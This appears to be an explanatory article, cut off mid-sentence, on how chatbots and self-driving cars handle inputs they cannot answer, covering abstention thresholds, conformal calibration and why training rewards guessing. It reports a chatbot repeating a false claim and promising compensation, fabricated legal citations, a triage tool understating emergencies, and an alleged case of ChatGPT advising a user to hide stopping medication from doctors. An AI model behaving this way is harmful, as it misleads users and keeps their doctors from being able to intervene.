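# Designing AI systems for situations they have no answer for: chatbots and self-driving cars

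## What it means for an AI system to have no answer

Engineers train a machine learning model on examples that do not cover every situation it will meet after release. Sooner or later it receives an input for which it has no good output, and most models produce an output anyway. A chatbot may then state a falsehood fluently, and a self-driving car may continue into danger, stop in a bad place or swerve when it should not. Designing for these situations means building a system that can detect, at least some of the time, that its output is unreliable, and then do something less harmful than guessing.

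### An invented campus and a flooded road

In June 2025 a man in China asked a chatbot about a real university, and the chatbot described a campus that does not exist. According to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*, it repeated the claim when he objected. When he produced evidence, it generated a suggestion that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court and a promise of 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) in compensation if the information was wrong. He sued for nearly 10,000 yuan and lost, partly because the false information had not affected his later decisions. Li's *Can you sue AI for lying?* (2026) also describes a non-existent campus, but Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG, who dates the dismissal to January 2026, describes the original error as a wrong campus address. Either error is called a hallucination, a plausible but false statement that a language model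 (the text-generating model inside a chatbot) produces as if it were true.

The car case happened in San Antonio, Texas, on 20 April 2026, when an empty robotaxi belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo told the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), that the vehicle detected flood water it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The water swept it into Salado Creek (Texas Public Radio, *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*, 2026). Nobody was injured. Waymo recalled the driving software of 3,791 vehicles.

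The chatbot's user had as much time as he wanted to check what he read, and he did check it. The car's output took effect within moments, before anyone could review it. Doing nothing is also a bigger problem for a car, because a stationary car is an obstacle, while a chatbot that gives no answer leaves its user about where he started. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reported that several Waymo robotaxis could not get through flooded streets in San Francisco in November 2026 and caused traffic jams, and that the company paused its service there.

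### Four situations and the right behaviour in each

Some questions have no answer for anyone, so more training data would not help. "When did the university open its lakeside campus?" has no answer if there is no such campus, and "Will this coin land heads?" has none before the toss. A chatbot should admit this and give the reason by correcting the false premise, asking for a missing detail, or stating the odds. A self-driving car faces a similar problem when a pedestrian at the kerb has not yet decided whether to cross. An explanation would not help here, so the car has to choose a speed that is safe whether or not she crosses.

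If the campus is real, plenty of people know its address, and the model may simply not have learned it. The chatbot should then abstain (give no answer, or say that it does not know), look the address up if it has a search tool, or defer, which means passing the decision to a person or another system. Replying "There is no such campus" would be as much a hallucination as making up an address. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives a hypothetical driving example of a traffic-sign detector that cannot recognise one particular sign after training, even though its developers chose the training settings with the best overall score. The sign may be an ordinary one, so little in the image would warn the car. The car's best protection is a second source, such as a map that records the sign. For a driverless car, deferring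 often means remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives information or advice but does not steer or brake.

An input can also cause trouble by being unlike the cases from which a system's training data came. The range and frequency of those cases is called the training distribution, and an input unlike them is usually called out-of-distribution. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes a delivery drone that flies at night with a vision model trained on daytime images. A chatbot has the same problem with a dialect that hardly appears in its training text. Nobody has measured the model's accuracy on such inputs, so even a confident output needs outside support before anyone relies on it. A chatbot can ask the user to rephrase, or abstain, but a car needs a fallback, which is the behaviour a system switches to when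 it cannot safely continue its normal task. Choosing a fallback is hard because a robot always has to take some action. In an interview with Creighton (2018), *Making AI Safe in an Unpredictable World*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich suggested that a car might slow down and pull off the road when it detects an anomaly, but added that on an icy day with traffic behind, braking hard for an unidentified object might be the worse choice.

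Finally, a system can read its input correctly and still be somewhere it should not operate. An operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which an automated driving system should work. Waymo classes its system as Level 4 on the scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body. According to a preliminary account from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Level 4 vehicle handles all the driving and monitoring without human intervention, but only within specific areas or conditions. No driver has to take over, so the system itself must manage its failures and reach a safe stop. The stable, stopped state it should reach when it cannot complete its trip is called a minimal risk condition. As Hodge and colleagues point out, the domain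 at Level 5, full automation, covers the whole real world, so a system could not leave it.

A Level 4 car outside its domain should decline to start a trip, or end one already under way in a minimal risk condition, however clear the road looks, because the developer's safety argument covered only that domain. Similarly, an airline's booking chatbot asked about the dose of a medicine may well generate the correct answer, but it should still send the user to a pharmacist because nobody tested it for that job.

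The Waymo car in San Antonio had information about the floodwater, but its software allowed it to slow down without stopping. Waymo's first repair, made the same day, was to narrow the conditions in which its cars were approved to drive. It used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude more of the conditions that raised the risk of meeting a flooded, higher-speed road, so a car no longer had to judge the water correctly to stay out of it. This also meant losing service. CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) reports that passengers there got their rides back only in September, after software updates that Waymo said would improve the detection of floodwater.

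These situations overlap. In another of Hodge and colleagues' examples, a car built for the European market encounters a Chinese traffic sign, which is outside the domain and probably also unlike the training data.

### Chance and lack of knowledge

A sensible forecaster gives heads a 50% chance with a fair coin, and also with a bent coin that nobody has ever tossed. If the forecaster then tosses each coin 1,000 times and the bent one lands heads 700 times, the forecast for the bent coin moves to about 70%, while the forecast for the fair coin stays at 50%.

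Aleatoric uncertainty comes from inherent randomness, and no further data will remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge and shrinks as knowledge grows. A probability of 50% can reflect either kind. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) surveys methods for withholding predictions or passing them on, and uses this distinction to sort the methods of abstaining. In ambiguity rejection, a model abstains on inputs close to the boundary between two classes, where cases from the two classes mix. In novelty rejection, it abstains on inputs far from its training data. For example, one medical system in the survey gives no prediction for patients younger than those in its training set. The survey also divides epistemic uncertainty into doubt about the choice of model structure and doubt about the values of the model's parameters.

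The distinction between chance and ignorance matters to designers because the remedies differ. More photographs of a rare sign will probably teach a model to read it, but no number of photographs of people at kerbs will settle which of them is about to step out. What counts as chance also depends on the information available. A pedestrian's next step may look random if the camera shows only her, and much less random if it also shows the crossing signal turning green.

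### Why confidence does not reveal novelty

Confidence is the probability that a system assigns to its own output being correct. A threshold is the confidence below which the system abstains, defers or falls back. A threshold is not enough to catch unfamiliar inputs, as a small example shows.

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "car", "cyclist" and "pedestrian". The usual probabilistic classifier outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each class, and the numbers must sum to 1. If the input is a horse, the classifier still has to divide 100% among those three classes. Many networks do this with the softmax function. The network computes a raw score s_i for each class i, and the probability of class i is exp(s_i) divided by the sum of exp(s_j) over all the classes. The scores below are invented, but a real network would do the same arithmetic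 with them.

| Image | Raw scores (car, cyclist, pedestrian) | Car | Cyclist | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist in daylight | 1, 4, 2 | 4.2% | 84.4% | 11.4% |
| Horse from the side | −5, −2, −4 | 4.2% | 84.4% | 11.4% |
| Person pushing a bicycle | 0, 3, 3 | 2.4% | 48.8% | 48.8% |
| Horse from behind | −3, −3, −3 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The horse from the side matches all three classes badly, and its raw scores are each six points lower than the real cyclist's. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the two images get identical probabilities. A 70% confidence threshold would accept this horse as a cyclist. It would reject the horse from behind, but it would also reject the person pushing a bicycle, who is ambiguous but not novel. Confidence therefore does not show whether an input is familiar.

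The method can fail even when the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy and 80% of the outputs given 80% confidence are right. Suppose that on ordinary streets the classifier labels 1,000 objects with 80% confidence and gets 800 right. Of the next 1,000 objects it labels with 80% confidence, 50 are horses. It gets 760 of the other 950 right and none of the horses, so its overall accuracy is 76%. A routine check might accept that figure and miss the failure on horses. Sinha and colleagues note that confidence measures are generally hard to keep calibrated once conditions shift, and that softmax outputs often assign high confidence to wrong answers on out-of-distribution data.

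Dietterich calls the underlying difficulty the open category problem. Standard classifier training assumes that the world contains only the kinds of object on the list. Adding a class called "something else" would require labelled examples, and nobody can collect examples of every object that might turn up on a road. This is why there is interest in runtime monitors, components that check a system while it operates and raise an alarm when its output should not be trusted. A monitor can use more information than the classifier's own percentages.

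A language model also divides 100% probability among fixed options, which are the possible next pieces of text. It has one advantage over the three-class detector, which is that it can generate "I don't know." Whether it does so at the right moments depends on how its developers trained it.

### The dispute over "out of distribution"

Sinha and colleagues observe that the field has no agreed, precise definition of "out of distribution". In the statistical sense, data are out of distribution when they come from a different probability distribution than the training data. The two distributions can differ in several ways. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and correct label does not. For example, images are darker at night, but a pedestrian is still a pedestrian. In label shift, the mix of labels changes, as when a pedestrian detector is used in a country where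 more people walk. In concept shift, the relation between input and label changes, as when a drone's worn actuators make the same command produce a different movement.

This reading is useful because engineers can compare two datasets before anything has gone wrong, and without settling what the system is for. It fits single inputs less well, because a distribution describes a population rather than a single image. Taken strictly, it also covers too much. A car's vision model learns from shuffled images of many trips in many kinds of weather, but a single trip usually has one kind of weather, so the inputs on a normal drive already differ in distribution from the training data. The reading also leaves out failures that occur without any shift, since a model can do badly on a rare input even when the two distributions are the same.

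Sinha and colleagues therefore focus on competence. They ask when a model's outputs are good enough for how the rest of the system uses them, and whether the whole system will fail at its task. A drone that misses a distant bird of an unfamiliar breed will probably be unharmed, but one that misses a nearby tree may crash, even though the two errors could look similar statistically. An alarm that responds only to unfamiliarity would go off in both cases, and a drone that landed at every alarm would complete few deliveries.

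The system-level view is harder to put into practice. A monitor of this kind has to predict the consequences of an error, which vary with speed, distance and what the other components are doing, and Sinha and colleagues present this as an open research problem. They also do not redefine "out of distribution", which is sensible because if it meant "whatever made the system fail", blaming a crash on an out-of-distribution input would explain nothing. It seems cleaner to keep the phrase for a statistical difference in the input and to ask separately whether the system fails.

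Waymo's recalls support keeping the two questions separate. The flooded car had already detected the water, so a better detector of strange inputs would not by itself have stopped it. In July 2026 Waymo reported that its cars might enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons: the software failed to recognise the zone, or it wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards. An alarm for unfamiliar scenes might help with the first problem, but fixing the second requires changing how the car chooses between dangers it has already detected.

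## Deciding how sure a system must be before it answers or acts

The car on the flooded road in San Antonio had enough information to show that the road ahead might be unsafe, but its software let it drive on. A designer has to decide in advance how much uncertainty should stop a system from answering or acting. That depends on how bad a mistake would be and how bad it would be to hold back, and in the simplest case the calculation is short.

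### Chow's rule

Suppose a chatbot has an answer ready with confidence p, and that the confidence is accurate. A wrong answer costs C, abstaining costs c, and a right answer costs nothing. If the chatbot answers, the expected cost is (1 − p)C. If it abstains, the cost is c. Answering is therefore at least as good when (1 − p)C ≤ c, which rearranges to

p ≥ 1 − c/C.

This is Chow's rule, after C. Chow, who worked on when a recognition system should reject an input in papers of 1957 and 1970.

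In a trivia game, a wrong answer might be four times as bad as "I don't know", so C = 4c and the threshold is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. For a drug dose, a wrong answer might be a hundred times as bad, so C = 100c and the threshold is 0.99. At 90% confidence, the chatbot should answer the trivia question, because the expected loss from answering is 0.4c, which is less than the c lost by abstaining. It should abstain on the dose, because the expected loss from answering is 10c. A chatbot with one threshold for everything would answer too readily about medicines or abstain too often at trivia, so it has to estimate the stakes of a question as well as its own accuracy. *Removable Defects* (2026) calls the threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant", and argues that a system is badly built if nobody can adjust its threshold as the stakes change. If the alternative to answering is to ask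 an expert, c has to include the expert's fee and the expert's own mistakes.

The rule needs a reliable p. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that the rule is optimal only for someone who knows the true probabilities exactly, which is impossible in practice. However, the estimate does not have to be exact. With c/C = 0.2, a system only has to know whether the probability is above 0.8, and *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that learning whether it is above 0.88 or 0.96 would not change the decision. An error in the estimate matters only if it puts an input on the wrong side of the threshold.

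High thresholds leave little room for such errors and are hard to check. Suppose a designer checks 100 dose answers the chatbot gave with 99% confidence and finds one mistake. A chatbot that was right only 97% of the time would make at most one mistake in about one in five such checks. At 97% accuracy, each answer has an expected loss of 3c, three times the loss from abstaining.

Unfamiliar inputs are a worse problem, because the horse in the earlier softmax example got the same confidence as a real cyclist. Narasimhan, in *Knowing what you don't know*, calls Chow's rule a surprisingly competitive baseline, but for such inputs he adds a second quantity, the ratio of how common an input is among outliers to how common it is among ordinary inputs. When the ratio is high, the system abstains even if it is confident. Estimating this ratio requires a sample that contains some outliers.

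### Why the threshold moves for a car

Suppose a car's sensors pick up an object on the road ahead that is harmless, such as a plastic bag, with probability p and solid otherwise. Continuing does 1,000 units of harm if the object is solid and none otherwise. Hard braking does 20 units of harm in either case, since it may injure a passenger or cause a collision from behind. The car should continue only if the expected harm of continuing, (1 − p) × 1,000, is less than 20, so p has to exceed 0.98.

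If a lorry is close behind, the loss from hard braking rises to 100 and the threshold for continuing falls to 0.90. If the object is 95% likely to be harmless, continuing has an expected loss of 50, so with that same estimate the car should brake on an empty road but continue in front of the lorry.

The algebra is the same as the chatbot's, with c = 20 or 100 and C = 1,000. But a chatbot's c is mostly a user's disappointment, which a designer can estimate once for each kind of question, while the car's c is a physical danger that changes from one second to the next. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes Chow's rule with a cost c(x) that depends on the input x, which is the form a car needs. The car then has to estimate c(x), as well as p, from its sensors. If it fails to notice the lorry, it will brake at p = 0.95 and incur a cost of 100 to avoid an expected cost of 50.

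These numbers keep the arithmetic simple but are too lenient for a real road. A car that continued whenever p was just above 0.98 would hit a solid object nearly once in fifty such decisions. If the penalty were 1,000,000 for a collision and still 20 for braking, the threshold would be 0.99998. At that threshold, a well-calibrated system would be wrong once in 50,000 decisions, so checking its error rate directly would take hundreds of thousands of labelled objects. The example also assumes that braking always prevents the collision.

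It leaves out milder actions as well. Suppose that, with or without the lorry, slowing gently costs 5, plus 200 for a less severe impact if the object is solid. At p = 0.95 the expected cost is 5 + 10 = 15, which is lower than that of braking or continuing in either case. On the empty road, the car should now brake hard when p is below 0.925, slow gently when p is between 0.925 and about 0.994, and continue when p is higher. A designer may gain more by finding an action like this than by refining the estimate of p.

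### Chatbots and cars compared

| | Chatbot | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Seconds or more, and the user can usually wait | Often a second or two |
| Does a person check the output first? | The user can, if willing and competent | No, in a driverless car |
| Reversibility | The user can discard a false answer until someone acts on it | Nobody can undo a collision |
| Who bears the harm? | The user first, then anyone affected by what the user does | Passengers and other people on the road |
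| Is there a neutral action? | Usually: abstain or ask a question | No: continuing, slowing and stopping all carry risk |

The chatbot column describes a careful person reading an answer at a desk. The record of serious harm gives reasons to doubt that people always use chatbots this way. If they did, a designer could set fairly low thresholds.

### False citations in court

In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers over a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up, as Hicks (2026) recounts in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. This happened even though courts should be a good place to catch hallucinations, since a lawyer usually has days to write a brief and a professional duty to verify it, and both the opposing side and the judge will read it.

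Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has collected such decisions ever since. His collection, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes decisions where a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, plus some where AI use was unconfirmed. At the end of December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave his total as 712. By 10 October 2026 it was 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. Hicks, writing in November, says most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

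The total has roughly tripled in under ten months, though some of the growth may come from judges checking more closely. It doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings written with AI were correct or how many false citations went unnoticed. Vaquill found that only 116 of the 587 US entries involving a lawyer recorded a professional sanction.

Individual cases reveal more about why the checking failed. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark dispute in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in a lawyer's brief did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations himself. After he filed more false citations, the judge entered a default judgment against his client, and the lawyer later had to pay nearly $39,000 in fees and costs. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn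 AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports a Louisiana case in which a law clerk caught fabricated quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge then found seven more false or misrepresented quotations.

Judges' offices have made the same mistake. A law clerk in Mississippi used an AI tool on a restraining order that cited a nonexistent appeal decision and attributed declarations to fictitious people. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that an appeals court moved the case to another judge in October 2026.

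Some of these errors are easy to catch. Free Law Project, the non-profit that published Hicks's article, offers a free tool that looks up whether a cited case exists. The tool can't check whether a real case supports the argument, which takes a careful reading. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) cites an analysis of 3,609 errors in which 53% were invented cases, 26% misrepresented real ones and 20% were false quotations, so a lookup tool would address about half.

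A designer can adjust Chow's rule for readers who check the chatbot's answers. If the reader catches a share q of wrong answers before they do damage, only the remaining 1 − q cause the loss C, and the threshold becomes 1 − c/((1 − q)C). With C = 100c, a reader who catches 90% of errors lowers the threshold from 0.99 to 0.90, ignoring the time spent checking. If the designer assumes such a reader but the actual user checks nothing, an answer given at 90% confidence has an expected loss of 10c, ten times the loss from abstaining. The designer should therefore measure q on real users.

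### Medical advice

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, came close to measuring it. They gave 1,298 people in the UK fictional medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and how urgently to seek care. Some participants used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they normally would. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was no better than the control group. This was partly because users left out symptoms. They were also poor at telling good suggestions from bad ones. Of the conditions the models suggested, 34.0% were correct, compared with 38.7% of those in the participants' final answers. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, and people may take more care over their own symptoms than over fictional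 ones. Still, a designer of a health chatbot should probably assume a q much closer to 0 than to 0.9.

In medical advice, too, some kinds of error do much more harm than others. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026, on written cases for which doctors had set the correct level of urgency. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, the tool recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. In 83 of 128 responses to non-urgent cases, it recommended more care than necessary, usually a scheduled appointment.

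Suppose that an unnecessary emergency visit does 20 units of harm and a missed emergency does 1,000, the same values used for braking and collisions. The tool should then send anyone whose chance of an emergency exceeds 2% to emergency care, accepting many unnecessary visits to miss few emergencies. Instead, its errors leaned toward less urgent care. When doctors considered both urgent and emergency care reasonable, it chose the less urgent option 72.7% of the time.

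The 64 emergency responses covered only two conditions, worsening asthma and a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people with diabetes, and 28 of the 33 misses were asthma cases. When Ramaswamy and colleagues tried four textbook emergencies, including stroke, none of the 128 responses understated the urgency. They also required the tool to pick a single level of urgency, so it could not ask a question or give conditional advice. In the asthma failures, the tool's explanation identified mildly raised carbon dioxide as an early warning sign, but the tool still recommended waiting.

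A lawsuit filed in October 2026 concerns a much slower sequence of events. The parents of a 31-year-old woman in Seattle allege that ChatGPT generated a plan for her to stop her epilepsy medicine over about 25 days and advised her to hide it from her doctors. She died in February 2026. IBTimes UK's *'Don't Tell Your Doctor'* (2026) notes that nobody has proven the claims in court. OpenAI called the situation "heartbreaking" and said it involved an older version of ChatGPT, according to Business Standard's *When AI chatbots become advisors, who is responsible when things go wrong?* (2026). Extra time is only useful if a competent person sees the output before it runs out. If the allegations are correct, the people qualified to stop this plan had weeks to do so but did not know about it.

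### Language models that act without supervision

Developers also connect language models to tools that let them send emails, pay invoices or delete files. Such a system, usually called an agent, resembles the car more than the chatbot on several rows of the table, because nobody checks its output before it takes effect, some of its actions are irreversible, and it can harm people who never used it. Like the chatbot, it normally has time and can stop to ask, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave two incomplete copies.

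The required confidence therefore depends on whether an output takes effect immediately, as it typically does in a car, or a competent person reads it first, as typically happens with a chatbot. For an agent, it makes sense to set a separate threshold for each action. A draft email that its owner will read might need 0.75, while deleting the only copy of a customer's records, with C = 1,000c, needs 0.999. Long tasks need even more care because errors accumulate. An agent that takes 20 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, independently, completes all 20 correctly only 82% of the time.

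*Removable Defects* argues that detecting that a task is out of scope takes far fewer resources than solving it, because the resources needed for detection grow only with the logarithm of 1 divided by the miss rate. Cutting misses from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 would then only double the resources needed. But that result comes from a statistical test between two known distributions, and a designer does not know the distribution of situations that nobody foresaw. The paper's advice to make the detector a separate component seems safer. It cites a proof that, when the model making the decision is limited in the functions it can learn, the best rule for rejecting inputs may not match any threshold on that model's own confidence.

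### Choosing a threshold from held-out data

So far we have assumed that the system's confidence is accurate. In practice, developers hold some labelled examples out of training, run the system on them, and count how many errors each threshold would let through. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. In the invented example below, a chatbot has attempted 1,000 held-out questions, and the developer has sorted them by confidence. The last two columns show the total cost of the errors and abstentions.

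| Questions answered | Errors | Coverage | Selective risk | Total cost if C = 4c | Total cost if C = 100c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 20% | 800c | 20,000c |
| Surest 800 | 90 | 80% | 11.3% | 560c | 9,200c |
| Surest 600 | 30 | 60% | 5% | 520c | 3,400c |
| Surest 400 | 8 | 40% | 2% | 632c | 1,400c |
| Surest 200 | 1 | 20% | 0.5% | 804c | 900c |
| None | 0 | 0% | undefined | 1,000c | 1,000c |

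A risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) traces one by moving the threshold from 0 to 1 and summarises it by the area under the curve, with a smaller area being better.

The total is lowest for trivia when the chatbot answers its surest 600 questions, and for drug doses when it answers its surest 200. The developer would set each threshold at the lowest confidence among those questions. This works even if the confidences are badly calibrated, as long as they put the questions in a useful order, because the developer counts the errors directly. The dose result is fragile, because a second error among the surest 200 would raise the total to 1,000c, which is no better than never answering.

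Selective risk is an average, so its column is easy to misread. The surest 600 questions are 95% right overall, but the 200 least sure of them contain 22 errors, so those are only 89% right. The threshold depends on this last group. Going from 800 answers to 600 removes 60 errors for 200 abstentions, or 0.30 errors per abstention. That is worthwhile at C = 4c, where each abstention must remove at least 0.25 errors. Going from 600 to 400 removes only 0.11 per abstention, which is too few. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) restates the general result, which Chow published in 1970, that the slope of the curve of errors against rejections equals the rejection threshold, here c/C.

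*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) measures the same trade-off with a single score, coverage × (1 − risk − threshold), which is zero for a model that always abstains. With a threshold of 0.75, answering only the 600 questions the model is most sure about scores 0.6 × (0.95 − 0.75) = 0.12, the highest of any row.

A better measure of confidence changes the curve, while moving the threshold only picks a different point on it. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares the average likelihood of an answer's text with a score from having the same model verify the answer. On a set of school science questions, Qwen-7B had an error rate of 36.9% at 80% coverage with the likelihood score and 27.1% with verification. With errors limited to 10%, verification raised coverage from 0.9% to 46.3%. The gain was much smaller on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common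 misconceptions, where a different likelihood score did better than verification. A developer would therefore have to draw the curve again for each kind of question.

A system can lower its error rate by abstaining more often or by giving better answers, and counting its correct answers helps tell these effects apart. *MuninAI* (2026) describes software that runs a language model for research groups. In one comparison, the software reduced the error rate on attempted answers from 51.8% to 10.4%, while coverage fell from 84.4% to 62.8%. Out of 1,000 questions, the model alone would get about 407 right, and with the software about 563. Abstaining more often cannot produce extra correct answers, so the software must also have improved the answers.

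### Conformal calibration

A risk of 5% on 600 past answers does not guarantee anything about the next one. Conformal calibration uses held-out data to give a guarantee of this kind, whatever the model. In its usual form a classifier outputs a set of labels instead of one, and the procedure has three steps:

1. Take n labelled examples that played no part in training. For each, compute a score s = 1 − (the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct label).
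2. Choose a tolerated error rate α. Sort the scores from low to high and take the k-th, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call this score q̂.
3. For a new input, output every label whose probability is at least 1 − q̂.

The guarantee is that

P(the set contains the correct label) ≥ 1 − α.

The ranks of the scores explain why. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, k is 90. If the new example comes from the same source as the 99 others, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined order (ignoring ties). It therefore has a 90% chance of falling in the first 90 places, in which case the set contains the correct label. This holds even if the classifier is poor or its probabilities are uncalibrated, though a poor classifier produces larger sets.

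If the 90th score is 0.85, the classifier from the softmax example outputs every label it gives a probability of at least 15%. The cyclist in daylight gets the set {cyclist}, and the person pushing a bicycle gets {cyclist, pedestrian}. A designer could let the car treat a single label as settled and drive cautiously when there are several.

The 90% guarantee applies to all inputs together, so the single labels the car relies on can be right less often than that. Suppose that out of 1,000 inputs, 700 get a single label and 300 get several. If the correct label is missing from 80 of the single-label sets and 20 of the others, the guarantee is met exactly, but the single labels are right only 88.6% of the time.

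The same argument can set a threshold for abstaining, using the 200 wrong answers in the risk–coverage table sorted from lowest to highest confidence. With α = 0.1, k is 201 × 0.9 = 180.9, which rounds up to 181. If the chatbot answers only when its confidence is above that of the 181st wrong answer, there is at most a 10% chance that it will answer a new question that it would get wrong. The share of delivered answers that are wrong can still exceed 10%, because it also depends on how hard the questions are.

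### When new inputs differ from the calibration data

The argument from ranks holds only if the new example is interchangeable with the old ones, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. Suppose that 90% of a car's calibration images are from daytime and 10% from night, and that the sets contain the correct label 95% of the time by day and 45% by night. The overall figure is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, as guaranteed. If the company then runs half of its trips at night with the same classifier and q̂, the figure drops to 70%, and for a car that only drives at night it is 45%.

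*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) studies this type of change, in which the mix of groups shifts. On synthetic data, its adapted methods kept the target coverage in cases where the standard method did not. The difference was smaller in hallucination detection, where both methods caught close to the target share of hallucinations on average, but the share varied more with the standard method. The adapted methods use a second classifier to estimate which group an input comes from, and their guarantee depends on how well calibrated that classifier is. They could correct for extra night driving if the calibration data include some night images.

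The condition can fail even when users ask the same questions. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small language models on four datasets, varying quantisation (storing the model's numbers less precisely to save memory) and temperature (which controls how random the choice of words is). When the models were calibrated and tested under the same settings, the results substantially overstated how reliable they were after the settings changed. A team that calibrates a full-precision model and then releases a compressed one loses its guarantee, so it should calibrate the version it will release.

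Recalibration does not help with an object that is missing from both the calibration data and the list of labels. The model assigns the horse seen from the side an 84.4% probability of being a cyclist, so the procedure outputs {cyclist}, a single label that a car would treat as settled. Lowering α would only add "pedestrian" and then "car" to the set.

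## Training and scoring a chatbot so that guessing does not pay

A confidence threshold helps only if the chatbot tends to be more confident when it is right, and if it abstains when its confidence is low. Both depend on its training. In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a language model from China, for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Kalai and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

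In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues use this example to explain why models guess. They argue that the first stage of training makes some false statements almost unavoidable, and that the usual way of grading models then rewards guessing. A later version, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, according to Georgia Tech's announcement of the same title.

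### Generating is at least as hard as judging

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate the distribution of a huge collection of text. The result is called a base model. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model will generally produce false statements even if the text contains none. Their proof compares generating statements with the seemingly easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

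Let V be the set of plausible statements that are valid and E the set of plausible statements that are false. The judge sees a valid statement from the training distribution half the time, and a random member of E the other half. Any base model can serve as the judge if it accepts a statement whenever it assigns that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of statements in E. Let J be the share of statements it misjudges, and let err be the probability that a statement the model generates is false. Then

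err ≥ 2J − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ measures how poorly calibrated the model is. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their total probability in the training distribution.

The proof bounds the judge's two kinds of error, accepting false statements and rejecting valid ones. Every false statement that the judge accepts has a probability above 1/|E| under the model, so the share of E that it accepts is at most the probability that the model generates an accepted falsehood. The share of the training distribution that the judge rejects is within δ of the probability that the model generates a rejected statement, whether false or valid. Valid statements contribute at most |V|/|E| to that probability, since there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. False and valid statements each make up half of the test,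 so adding these bounds gives 2J ≤ err + |V|/|E| + δ.

Some people's birthdays appear nowhere in the training text. For each of these people there are 364 false dates (ignoring leap years) and two valid responses, the true date and "I don't know". A model that has learned only that birthdays are dates gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, correctly for the false ones and wrongly for the true ones, which makes J = 1/2. Because the judge accepts nothing, δ = 0. The formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

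The model could avoid these errors by always generating "I don't know". If the training text always gives a date in such places, δ would be 1 and the bound would allow an error rate of zero. A base model does not normally behave this way, because pretraining pushes δ down. If the model gave the accepted statements too little total probability, scaling all their probabilities up slightly would improve its fit to the text, and training tends to make improvements that simple. A base model therefore makes errors partly because it is well calibrated.

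### Facts that appear only once

The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, predicts from the training data alone how often a base model will encounter a birthday it has never seen. The probability that the next observation is new is roughly the share of past observations that occurred exactly once. This is because an observation removed at random from the data is new to the remaining data only if it had occurred once.

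Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthdays appear there only once. Then about 20% of further birthday questions from the same source will probably be about people whose birthdays never appear in the text, and a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The model may still get the birthdays that appear once right, since they serve only to estimate how many others are missing.

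For facts with no pattern behind them, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

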